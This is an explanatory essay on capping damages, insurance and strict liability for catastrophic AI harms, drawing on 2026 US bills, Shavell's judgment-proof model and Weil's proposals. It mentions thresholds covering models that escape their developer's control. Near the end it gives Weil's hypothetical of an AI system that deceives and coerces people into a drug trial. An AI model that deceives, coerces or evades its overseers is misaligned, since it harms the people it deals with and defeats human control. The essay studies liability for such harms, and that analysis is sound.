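# Damage Caps and Tiered Compensation Schemes for Catastrophic AI Harms

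## What counts as a catastrophic AI harm and who would pay for it today

A damage cap is a legal limit on how much a liable party must pay for one event. A tiered compensation scheme divides the cost of a disaster among several payers in a fixed order, usually the company that caused it, then the rest of its industry, then the state. Legislatures have created such arrangements for nuclear accidents, oil spills and terrorist attacks. Lawyers and economists now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI), because a very capable model could contribute to a disaster that costs more than its developer owns.

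No enacted statute appears to create a damage cap or tiered compensation scheme for AI harms. If an AI model contributed to the deaths of several hundred people in December 2026, survivors and the families of the dead would depend on ordinary injury law, the developer's money and any insurance the developer had bought.

### The ordinary rules of liability

A court that finds a company liable for an injury orders it to pay compensatory damages for the victim's losses, such as medical bills, lost wages, a destroyed building, and pain. American courts can add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct, such as reckless disregard of a known danger. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages will be constitutional. Compensatory damages have no comparable general limit.

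Whether the company owes anything depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the ordinary rule, the claimant must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. For an AI model, the claimant must show what a careful developer would have tested or blocked, which is hard while the industry has few settled practices and the developer holds most of the records. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. Product liability law is nominally strict for defective products, but in many American states a claim about a bad design or a missing warning depends on what a reasonable manufacturer would have done.

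Courts also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Whether training a frontier model (the most capable kind of general AI model) meets that test is an open question. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill the advocacy group wrote for state legislatures, would settle the question by statute.

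Other doctrines could defeat a claim even against a careless developer. If a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a pathogen, the developer will argue that the terrorist's crime is the legal cause of the deaths, and a claimant will usually have to show that the crime was foreseeable. Under the economic loss rule, a business that loses income in a cyberattack, with no injury to its staff or its property, often cannot recover from a stranger in negligence. The developer might therefore not be liable for a large part of the cost of a major cyberattack.

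Still, AI companies have no general exemption from liability. Section 230, a 1996 US statute, generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) report in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that it is usually read as giving no protection to companies whose own models generate the content. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for defamation and wrongful death, and one case has ended in a settlement.

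### Caps, layers, pools and backstops

A cap limits how much a claimant can collect but leaves these rules in place, so the claimant still has to prove liability. Immunity goes further, since a protected party owes nothing as long as it meets the stated conditions.

A tiered scheme divides compensation into layers, each of which pays only after the one below it has run out. An industry pool is money that the firms in an industry owe jointly when any one of them causes a disaster. A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above a stated amount. Suppose a statute assigned the first $5 billion of a loss to the developer, the next $20 billion to a pool and everything above that to the government. In a $30 billion disaster, the developer would pay $5 billion plus its share of the pool, and taxpayers would pay $5 billion.

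### Where recent texts draw the line

Any special regime for catastrophes needs a threshold that separates them from ordinary accidents. Recent American texts set similar numerical thresholds, but for very different purposes.

California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A later Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261), uses the same figures. It counts an incident only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or something like a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a later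 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, follows the same pattern and excludes falls in share value from property damage.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used the 50-person and $1 billion figures in the draft AEGIS Act it circulated in Congress in October 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that under the draft, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent and come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls.

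| Text | People | Property damage | Purpose of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (enacted) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Defines the risks that developers must plan for and report |
| SB 3261, Illinois General Assembly | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Same, with a ban on deploying models that pose unreasonable risk |
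| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Defines the risks behind federal audits, reports and emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Lets a federal judge suspend a model |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Defines the harms for which developers could gain a shield from liability |
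| Model bill, Future of Life Institute | 100 or more killed, or 500 or more substantially injured | More than $1 billion | Makes developers strictly liable |

Besides setting a different casualty threshold, the Future of Life Institute's model bill adds up deaths and injuries from all of one developer's models over twelve months, while the California formula requires a single incident. The model bill also covers significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage. Of these texts, it is therefore the only one under which a power failure that caused $800 million in damage and killed nobody would be catastrophic. A single attack that killed 60 people would meet the thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act but fall short of the death thresholds in SB 3444 and the model bill.

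Such differences matter much more when the threshold determines who gets paid than when it only determines which risks a developer must write about. Under the model bill, families in a disaster with 99 deaths would have only ordinary claims such as negligence, but a hundredth death would give all of them a strict liability claim. Under SB 3444, a hundredth death could instead qualify the developer for the liability shield. Under either bill, lawyers would have reason to fight over the number of deaths and which ones belong to the same event.

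### The law in December 2026

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In the November midterm elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, effective in January. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear how the new majority would approach AI.

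The states have gone further, though not toward compensating victims. California and New York have enacted laws on frontier safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites Representative Lori Trahan's office as saying that Illinois has too. The California and New York laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can seek civil penalties from those that do not comply. These penalties may make developers more careful, but the money goes to the government, not to victims.

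The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would extend this approach to the whole country. The House text allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. It requires the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers to assess their safety measures. It gives those verifiers immunity from suits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The claimant must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil courts normally apply. These provisions neither cap a developer's liability nor create a compensation fund, and victims of a badly audited model could rarely sue the auditor.

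The bill has made little progress. Saxena reported in September that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that by late November Trahan had published an outline of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws, but no bill text had followed.

Democrats released two proposals on AI harms on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) described it as draft legislation for people harmed by AI systems. Senator Maria Cantwell's principles, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), call for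 federal safety standards and an independent audit before a covered model's release. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* adds that Cantwell wants legal accountability for foreseeable harms. The published accounts of both proposals cover who can sue and for what, but describe no cap on damages and no compensation fund.

The same is true of the draft under negotiation among the Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, describes a "duty of care" that the commerce secretary would enforce by requesting proof of reasonable precautions and sending in government auditors. The phrase comes from negligence law, but the reported enforcement is regulatory. The draft would also block states from enforcing their own laws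 on certain risks from AI models. Whether that would extend to damages suits would depend on any final text.

Other bills would widen liability directly. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has circulated a draft that would place a duty of care on developers and let injured people sue them under product liability rules. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack computers, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Democrats were also preparing legislation on company liability in November, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Congress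 has so far debated when a developer should be liable, and has given much less attention to how much it should owe after a very large disaster and who should pay the rest.

The European Union has also set no cap on liability for AI harms. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but in 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. It also removes an option in the old directive that let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items at €70 million or more.

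### What insurers cover

Liability insurance is the only outside source of money that developers already have. An insurer pays claims up to a set limit, except for the kinds of claim that the policy lists as exclusions. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions with American regulators in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted one exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse a claim based only on an allegation that AI was used.

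Insurers have pulled back somewhat less than these filings suggest. They don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG, for one, has said it has no current plans to use its own. Insurers wrote most existing business policies before generative AI spread, and those policies are generally thought to cover it. The losses that count toward the catastrophe thresholds are bodily injury and damage to physical property. CSIS finds that claims for such losses from AI defects remain insurable, for now, under ordinary liability policies.

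The larger problem is that coverage limits are low. Specialist insurers sell AI cover with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. In October 2025, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the policy, reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. That figure is more than a year old and may have changed. If it still holds, the policy would cover less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that the thresholds require, and claims unrelated to a catastrophe could use up the money first. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

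Both companies have reportedly looked at captives, subsidiaries that a firm funds to insure itself. A captive can buy some reinsurance (insurance for insurers), but most of its money is the developer's own, so it adds little to what victims could already recover.

Insurers offer little coverage for catastrophic AI harms because insurance relies on pooling many risks that rarely cause losses at the same time, and a fault in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies in the same week. Insurers also cannot see how their customers use AI, so they struggle to charge careless firms more than careful ones. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, applied a standard nine-part test of insurability and found that generative AI failed three parts and strained five others. CSIS concludes that Congress should prepare a federal backstop.

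Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, American scholars of tort and insurance law, think that fears about insurability are exaggerated. Some of the CSIS material supports them. Cyber insurance also began with exclusions and grew into a specialist market, although that took about 20 years, and the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about everyday claims against businesses that use AI, but their view is harder to extend to the largest disasters. In mature lines such as property insurance, a very large company can buy billions of dollars of cover, so a loss of tens of billions would strain the private market even if insurers understood AI perfectly.

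Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to a customer to what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. This cap generally binds only the customer who agreed to it, so a bystander injured in an attack on a hospital can still sue for the full amount.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has $60 billion of reachable assets, meaning all that a court could collect from it, including insurance. Each year it runs a 1 in 50 chance of causing a $2 billion loss (event A), a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $40 billion loss (event B) and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss (event C). It carries $300 million of insurance, and the example assumes that courts hold it liable for everything, which is far from certain under the rules above. Its insurers would pay 15 percent of event A and less than 1 percent of event B, and the developer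 could cover the rest itself. In event C, its $60 billion would cover 6 percent of the loss. The other $940 billion would fall on the victims, their own health, life and property insurers, and any government that chose to help afterwards.

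## How the size of a possible judgment affects precaution

The hypothetical developer's $60 billion would cover only a small part of event C, the $1 trillion loss. That shortfall affects how much the developer spends on safety years before any disaster, because a company that cares only about its own money won't spend more to avoid a disaster than the disaster would cost it.

### The expected payment

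The standard economic model describes a risk-neutral firm, one that treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a certain cost of $1 million. After a disaster, the firm pays the smallest of three amounts: the loss, the legal cap (if there is one) and its reachable assets. Multiplying that amount by the disaster's yearly probability, and adding up the results for every disaster the firm might cause, gives its expected payment:

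Expected payment = sum over all events of probability × min(loss, cap, reachable assets)

The firm buys a precaution if the precaution costs less than the resulting fall in the firm's expected payment. Society gains from any precaution that costs less than the resulting fall in expected harm, where harm includes the full loss from every event. The two tests give the same result as long as the loss is smaller than both the cap and the firm's assets.

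Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how an injurer behaves when its assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. In his example, an injurer has $30,000 and faces liability for $100,000. It will treat the accident the same as one that costs $30,000, because it doesn't have the other $70,000.

In the model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. More care lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral injurer who is strictly liable, but whose assets y are smaller than L, minimizes x + p(x)y instead and spends too little on care. For example, an injurer whose assets equal a tenth of the loss stops when another dollar of care would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm, whereas the best level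 for society is reached when another dollar would prevent only one.

Some evidence suggests that real firms behave this way. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental liability by Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) and Boomhower (2019) as strong evidence of the effect. Those studies concern firms with too little money to pay a full judgment. In the model, a legal cap has the same effect as limited assets, but whether this holds for real firms that could pay more than the cap is a separate empirical question.

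### Two caps on one developer

The worked example shows what a cap adds to the problem. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Society | Developer, no cap | Developer, $15 billion cap | Developer, $1 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A (1 in 50, $2 billion) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Event B (1 in 1,000, $40 billion) | 40 | 40 | 15 | 1 |
| Event C (1 in 10,000, $1 trillion) | 100 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
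| Total expected cost | 180 | 86 | 56.5 | 21.1 |
| Value of halving event B's probability | 20 | 20 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of halving event C's probability | 50 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Suppose a testing program costs $10 million a year and would halve the probability of event B, preventing $20 million of expected harm. With no cap, a developer would buy it. Under a $15 billion cap, the program would save the developer only $7.5 million, so the developer would turn it down. A program at the same price that halved the probability of event C would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but the developer would refuse it even with no cap because it would save the developer only $3 million.

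A cap therefore weakens incentives most for losses that the developer could have paid. For event B, the $15 billion cap removes $12.5 million of a $20 million incentive. For event C, insolvency already removes $47 million of a $50 million incentive, and the cap removes another $2.25 million. A cap above $60 billion would make no difference to this developer. A $1 billion cap would affect even event A, the most likely of the three, halving the developer's incentive to prevent it.

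Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends capping AI developers' liability partly on the ground that solvency already limits it in practice. That is correct for event C. It would be a poor defense of a $15 billion cap, but Trout proposes setting the cap well above what developers could pay and requiring them to carry insurance.

These figures assume that claimants always win. If they had an even chance of winning, the developer's expected payments would halve, and so would its financial incentive to take care. Claimants' odds may be worst for the largest losses. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that judges sometimes find ways to limit a company's liability for large-scale harm because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair.

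### Care and activity

Shavell's analysis covers two decisions: how safely a firm does something (care) and how much of it the firm does (the activity level). A motorist can take more care by slowing down, or can reduce the activity level by driving fewer miles. For an AI developer, care includes testing a model before release and protecting it from theft. The activity level includes how many frontier models the developer trains and how widely it offers them.

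A penalty that is too small distorts a company's decisions about whether to take on a risky activity and how much to spend on safety. In one of Shavell's illustrations, an electric utility with $100 million of assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose only its $100 million. Once the plant is running, the utility also spends too little on operating it safely.

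The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose the developer's models earn it $100 million a year before liability costs. They also cause $180 million of expected harm, so if the profit were their only benefit, society would be better off without them. But without a cap, the developer expects to pay only $86 million in liability, so it keeps the models running for an expected profit of $14 million. A $15 billion cap would raise that profit to $43.5 million.

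Profit is rarely the only benefit, though, because users often gain more from a product than they pay for it, and other companies can learn from it. If those outside benefits came to $94 million a year, they would offset the harm that the uncapped developer ignores, and it would be right to keep the models running. This is a serious argument for limiting liability, and Trout makes a version of it, saying that frontier AI's potential benefits to others justify keeping insurance premiums affordable. However, the argument applies only to the activity level. The benefits to users don't make it sensible to skip a $10 million precaution that would prevent $20 million of harm.

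Trout also suggests, without giving data, that safety spending against rare disasters responds little to the size of the penalty, so a cap far above $200 billion would mainly reduce activity. A developer with compulsory insurance might well reduce its activity, since a higher cap would mean a higher premium. Without extra insurance, raising a cap that already exceeds the developer's assets should affect neither care nor activity.

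Shavell finds that a shortage of assets reduces care less under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes every precaution the court expects owes nothing even if the disaster happens, whereas under strict liability a precaution only reduces the firm's chance of having to pay.

Suppose a precaution costs $4 million a year and would halve the probability of event C, and that courts would find a developer negligent for not taking it. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer $3 million, so the developer does not take it. Under negligence, it saves the entire $6 million expected payment, so the developer takes it. A $15 billion cap would cut that saving to $1.5 million, and the developer would no longer take the precaution.

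This advantage of negligence depends on courts knowing which precautions to require, and it is doubtful that they know this for AI. Negligence also does not restrain the activity level, since a careful developer owes no damages no matter how many models it trains.

Shavell's comparison assumes that care takes effort rather than money. Richard MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more of it than negligence does. Limited assets can encourage spending on care partly because a bankrupt firm would have lost the money to claimants anyway, a point Trout credits to the economist T. Randolph Beard. This discount is tiny for rare disasters. If the chance of bankruptcy is 1 in 10,000, a dollar of precaution effectively costs the firm 99.99 cents.

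### Ways to make up for missing assets

Larger damages cannot deter a firm that would already lose everything, so Shavell considers other remedies. Voluntary insurance is unlikely to solve the problem. At a fair price, full cover for event C would cost the developer $100 million a year, and $94 million of that would pay for losses that other people would otherwise bear, so a risk-neutral developer would not buy it.

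A law that required full insurance would correct the activity level under strict liability, because the premium would make the developer pay for all the harm it expects to cause. It would correct the level of care only if insurers could observe how careful the developer was and set the premium accordingly. If they couldn't, a fully insured firm in Shavell's model would take no care. In his example, a utility with $200 million must buy $1 billion of cover. It might then cut back on training and inspections that its insurer cannot observe, even though it would have paid for them if its own $200 million had been at stake.

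The supply of insurance is also limited. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total, and puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers (the capital they hold beyond what they expect to owe) at about $1.1 trillion. Event C alone would use up nearly all of that surplus.

A minimum asset requirement would keep out firms that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case. For event C, the minimum would have to be $1 trillion, which would exclude practically every developer. The threat of prison can influence people who have no more money to lose, but Shavell notes that criminal penalties are costly for society to impose.

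Safety regulation can work even when a developer lacks the assets to pay for the harm it might cause, because the developer has to comply before anything goes wrong. But the regulator has to know what to require. A developer that complies also still doesn't pay for the harm it causes, so it has too little reason to limit its activity. Since each of these remedies is imperfect, Shavell suggests that a combination would work best.

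Scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues would make tort law secondary to regulation, partly because it can't give a company adequate financial reasons to avoid harm larger than its capitalization. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the core policy problem. In the worked example, Weil's position is convincing for events A and B, where a developer with uncapped liability has the same reasons to take care as society does. It is much weaker for event C, unless the law adds something to ordinary damages.

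### Unknown probabilities and optimistic firms

The model assumes that the developer knows how likely each disaster is, but nobody knows this for frontier AI. A wrong estimate can affect precaution as much as a cap. If the developer believed event B had a 1 in 10,000 chance instead of 1 in 1,000, halving that chance would seem to be worth $2 million a year, not $20 million. A $4 billion cap would have the same effect on a developer that knew the true odds.

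Such mistakes seem to be common. Trout reviews psychological research finding that people tend either to treat very small probabilities as zero or to exaggerate them greatly, and that managers have similar biases. A developer that treats the chance of a disaster as zero will ignore a possible judgment, whatever its size. One that exaggerates the chance might take too much care, but Trout thinks the evidence on balance points to too little care. Older firms do better in industries that have already had disasters.

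Competition may make this worse by selecting for optimists. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. For example, two equally skilled developers might disagree about the probability of event B. The one that puts it at 1 in 1,000 spends a year on extra tests, while the one that puts it at 1 in 10,000 releases its model immediately and wins the market. Trout argued in 2024 that the most successful AI developers are therefore probably those that most underestimate the risks.

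Firms quickly learn to correct mistakes about frequent accidents, but a developer could underestimate a 1 in 1,000 risk for decades without finding out. In a later paper, Trout cites research showing that founders tend to be more optimistic, overconfident and willing to take risks than other people, and argues that venture capital rewards them for it. This makes it plausible that the leading AI companies underestimate disasters more than their rivals do, but it isn't direct evidence. Some customers will pay for a safer product, which helps cautious firms, but mainly when those customers are the likely victims.

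If the leading developers are too optimistic, liability of any size will deter them less than the table suggests. A cap would then reduce deterrence by less too, but it would still take the same amount of money away from victims.

A large potential judgment can also discourage developers from finding out what the risks are, because a developer whose own tests reveal a danger has created evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that society relies heavily on developers to discover and understand these risks. In a passage published by The ALI Adviser, he calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain respects and urges government or independent experts to investigate the dangers themselves.

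The formula doesn't distinguish between a precaution that prevents a disaster and a legal strategy that keeps the developer from losing in court. Trout gives the example of destroying records of one's own negligence, which reduces liability without reducing harm. Uncapped damages increase the reward for both the precaution and the legal strategy. Stricter liability would make hiding fault less useful, since claimants would no longer have to prove fault.

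### What owners and managers stand to lose

Managers make a company's decisions but bear little of a very large loss. An executive who stays for four years has about a 1 in 250 chance of being in charge when event B happens, while the cost of preventing it reduces profits every quarter. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who observes that short tenures and quarterly earnings reports make it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. Even an uncapped judgment against the company won't change managers' incentives unless their own pay or careers depend on it.

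Owners, however, can lose more than a court could collect, because they also lose the company's future profits if it fails. Suppose the owners' stake in the developer is worth $300 billion while it survives, but a court could collect only $60 billion of that. If event C would destroy the company, halving its probability would be worth $15 million a year to the owners, five times what the formula gives. A $15 billion cap that let the company survive would reduce that value to $0.75 million a year, so the cap would weaken incentives more than the table shows.

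A struggling company may not respond this way. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms can fail because of an accident or poor profits. A firm mainly in danger from an accident may take more care than is efficient, while one mainly in danger from poor profits takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. Trout thinks the second case fits many AI start-ups, which lose money quickly and can fail if they fall behind their rivals.

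Reachable assets can also shrink in a disaster. In 2025 Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay an unexpected $20 billion, but that many start-ups probably couldn't. OpenAI's ability to pay depended on whether its investors would put in more money. Trout's financial figures are out of date, and the largest start-ups are worth far more now. But a start-up's value lies largely in software, reputation and skilled staff, and staff can leave after a catastrophe. If the developer's $60 billion fell to $30 billion during event B, it could no longer pay for that event in full.

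Even without the threat of a court judgment, developers have reason to take care to protect their reputations. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, public and regulatory hostility damaged the whole American nuclear industry. Operators had learned that one careless company could hurt them all, so they set up a body to inspect one another's plants.

A cap on damages would leave in place the pressure to protect the industry's reputation. But a developer that causes a disaster shares the reputational damage with its competitors, so each company still has too little reason to prevent one. Nuclear operators already faced this shared risk before Three Mile Island, yet they organized themselves only after the accident. A government that considers AI essential might also rescue a developer after a disaster, which would reduce its owners' expected losses.

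### Disasters that leave no court to sue in

In the most extreme case, a disaster could destroy the courts or kill everyone who might sue. The developer would expect to pay nothing for that event, with or without a cap. Its owners and staff would still have reason to prevent it, since they would die too, but they would be counting only their own lives.

Weil has proposed that courts address some of this risk by letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, with punitive damages for the larger disaster that might have happened. He discusses the idea in the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024).

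Ordinary liability can indirectly reduce the risk of the largest disasters when the same precaution also works against smaller ones. Better control of a model that can hack computers might prevent both a $40 billion attack and a much larger one. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million a year and would halve the probabilities of both event B and event C, preventing $70 million of expected harm. An uncapped developer would buy it because it saves $23 million in expected liability, mostly from event B. Under a $15 billion cap, the developer would save only $8.25 million and would not buy it, leaving the trillion-dollar disaster twice as likely as it would be with the precaution.

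## Uncapped liability

Under uncapped liability, the law sets no maximum on what a liable party owes for one event. This is one option if a cap on damages weakens a developer's reasons to take care. American courts already apply this rule to compensatory damages in most injury cases, so a legislature could keep it for AI without passing a new law.

Uncapped liability doesn't guarantee full payment, because a court can order a company to pay far more than it has. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). An AI system might help someone spread a worse virus, and no single company could pay for that much damage.

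The absence of a cap matters most to victims when the developer is solvent. In event B of the worked example, victims lose $40 billion, and a $15 billion cap would cost them $25 billion that the developer could have paid. In event C, the same cap would cost them $45 billion, but that is only 4.5 percent of their $1 trillion loss.

### The ARCH Act

The AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act, a model bill published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm its model caused, and could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

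Claimants would still have to show that the model caused the harm. The bill has no clause on criminals who misuse a model, so a developer might argue that a terrorist's crime was the legal cause of the deaths. The Future of Life Institute clearly wants to cover such cases, since its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), uses a model's help with a bioweapon as an example. A legislature that agreed would do well to add a clause on criminal misuse.

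The bill applies to companies that control a frontier model and have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in a training run. It also covers a parent company that manages day-to-day model development, so a large company could not avoid liability by moving its models into a poorly funded subsidiary. Passive investors and most companies that only deploy a model are not liable under the bill.

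If several frontier developers contributed to a model, they would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the whole judgment from any one of them. Suppose a second developer with $10 billion of assets takes a model from the worked example's developer, trains it further and causes event B. Victims could collect all $40 billion from the original developer. If the court assigned half the responsibility to the second developer, the original developer could sue it for $20 billion but would recover at most $10 billion. Joint liability moves some of the risk of insolvency from victims to the richer developer. It helps victims much less in event C, where the two companies together could pay only 7 percent of the loss.

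A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after publication. Contracts could not waive claims under the bill, force them into arbitration or make a customer reimburse the developer. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or reasonably should have discovered it.

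The bill does not cap damages. It limits each civil penalty that a state attorney general seeks for a violation to $5 million, unless the harm involves critical infrastructure. These penalties are separate from victims' compensation. Because the bill does not define "violation", a court would have to decide whether a disaster that killed 200 people was one violation or 200, which would make the maximum total penalty $5 million or $1 billion.

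As published, the bill also does not require insurance or create a compensation fund. Yet the Future of Life Institute argues that a single failure could do more damage than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb." If so, many victims could win judgments that nobody can pay.

### Profit, knowledge and cost

Supporters of uncapped strict liability argue that developers should bear the full cost of the risk because they profit from it and know more about it than anyone else.

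The argument from profit is partly about fairness. Law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), compares a frontier developer to the owner of a pet tiger, who must pay for a bite even after taking reasonable precautions. The usual objection is that full liability could discourage AI whose benefits reach people who never pay the developer. Weil answers that if the benefits exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to continue at roughly the same pace, with higher prices covering the liability, but his answer works only for benefits that someone pays for.

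Weil's better reply is that governments should subsidize the remaining benefits directly. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* calls letting developers escape some of their risks a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy." The worked example supports him. A $15 billion cap saves the developer $29.5 million a year in expected liability, and would save it $54.5 million if the developer became careless and the chance of event B doubled. A research grant would not grow if the recipient became more dangerous. Weil concedes that governments can misdirect grants too, but that is a weak reason to prefer a subsidy that grows with the danger.

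The argument from knowledge is that developers are best placed to prevent a disaster. In its case for a companion bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) points out that developers have exclusive control over a model's design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. Weil adds that regulators cannot yet write rules that would make a very capable model safe. Negligence law would require only well-established precautions, whereas strict liability also gives developers a reason to find new ones, or to delay a release until better ones exist.

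Developers may know more than regulators and still underestimate the risk. To address this, Weil proposes requiring insurance in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan (2024), so that a developer has to convince a more cautious insurer that its model is safe. This defense does not apply to the ARCH Act, which has no such requirement. The argument is also weaker for published weights, since a developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies that other people run.

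Insolvency is the main obstacle to making developers bear the whole cost, and insurance can't easily cover what they are unable to pay. In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* also describes specialist AI policies that exclude "black-box" systems, meaning those the policyholder can't explain. Read literally, such an exclusion could apply to almost any frontier model.

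Weil would have regulators set the required cover according to the worst harm they think a model could do. A developer that could find neither an insurer nor investors willing to put up the money could not deploy the model. For a model capable of event C, that would amount to a ban. Weil accepts this because he thinks a company's ability to buy insurance is a better test of whether a model's benefits exceed its costs than a regulator's decision.

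A cap never increases what victims can collect from the developer, so it could leave them better off only if the law required something in return, such as insurance or money from other companies.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's other answer to insolvency is to make developers pay for the risk of the largest disasters before they happen. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. He proposes that when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster, the court should add punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen.

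In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. The drug injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 of harm to each, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each injured participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

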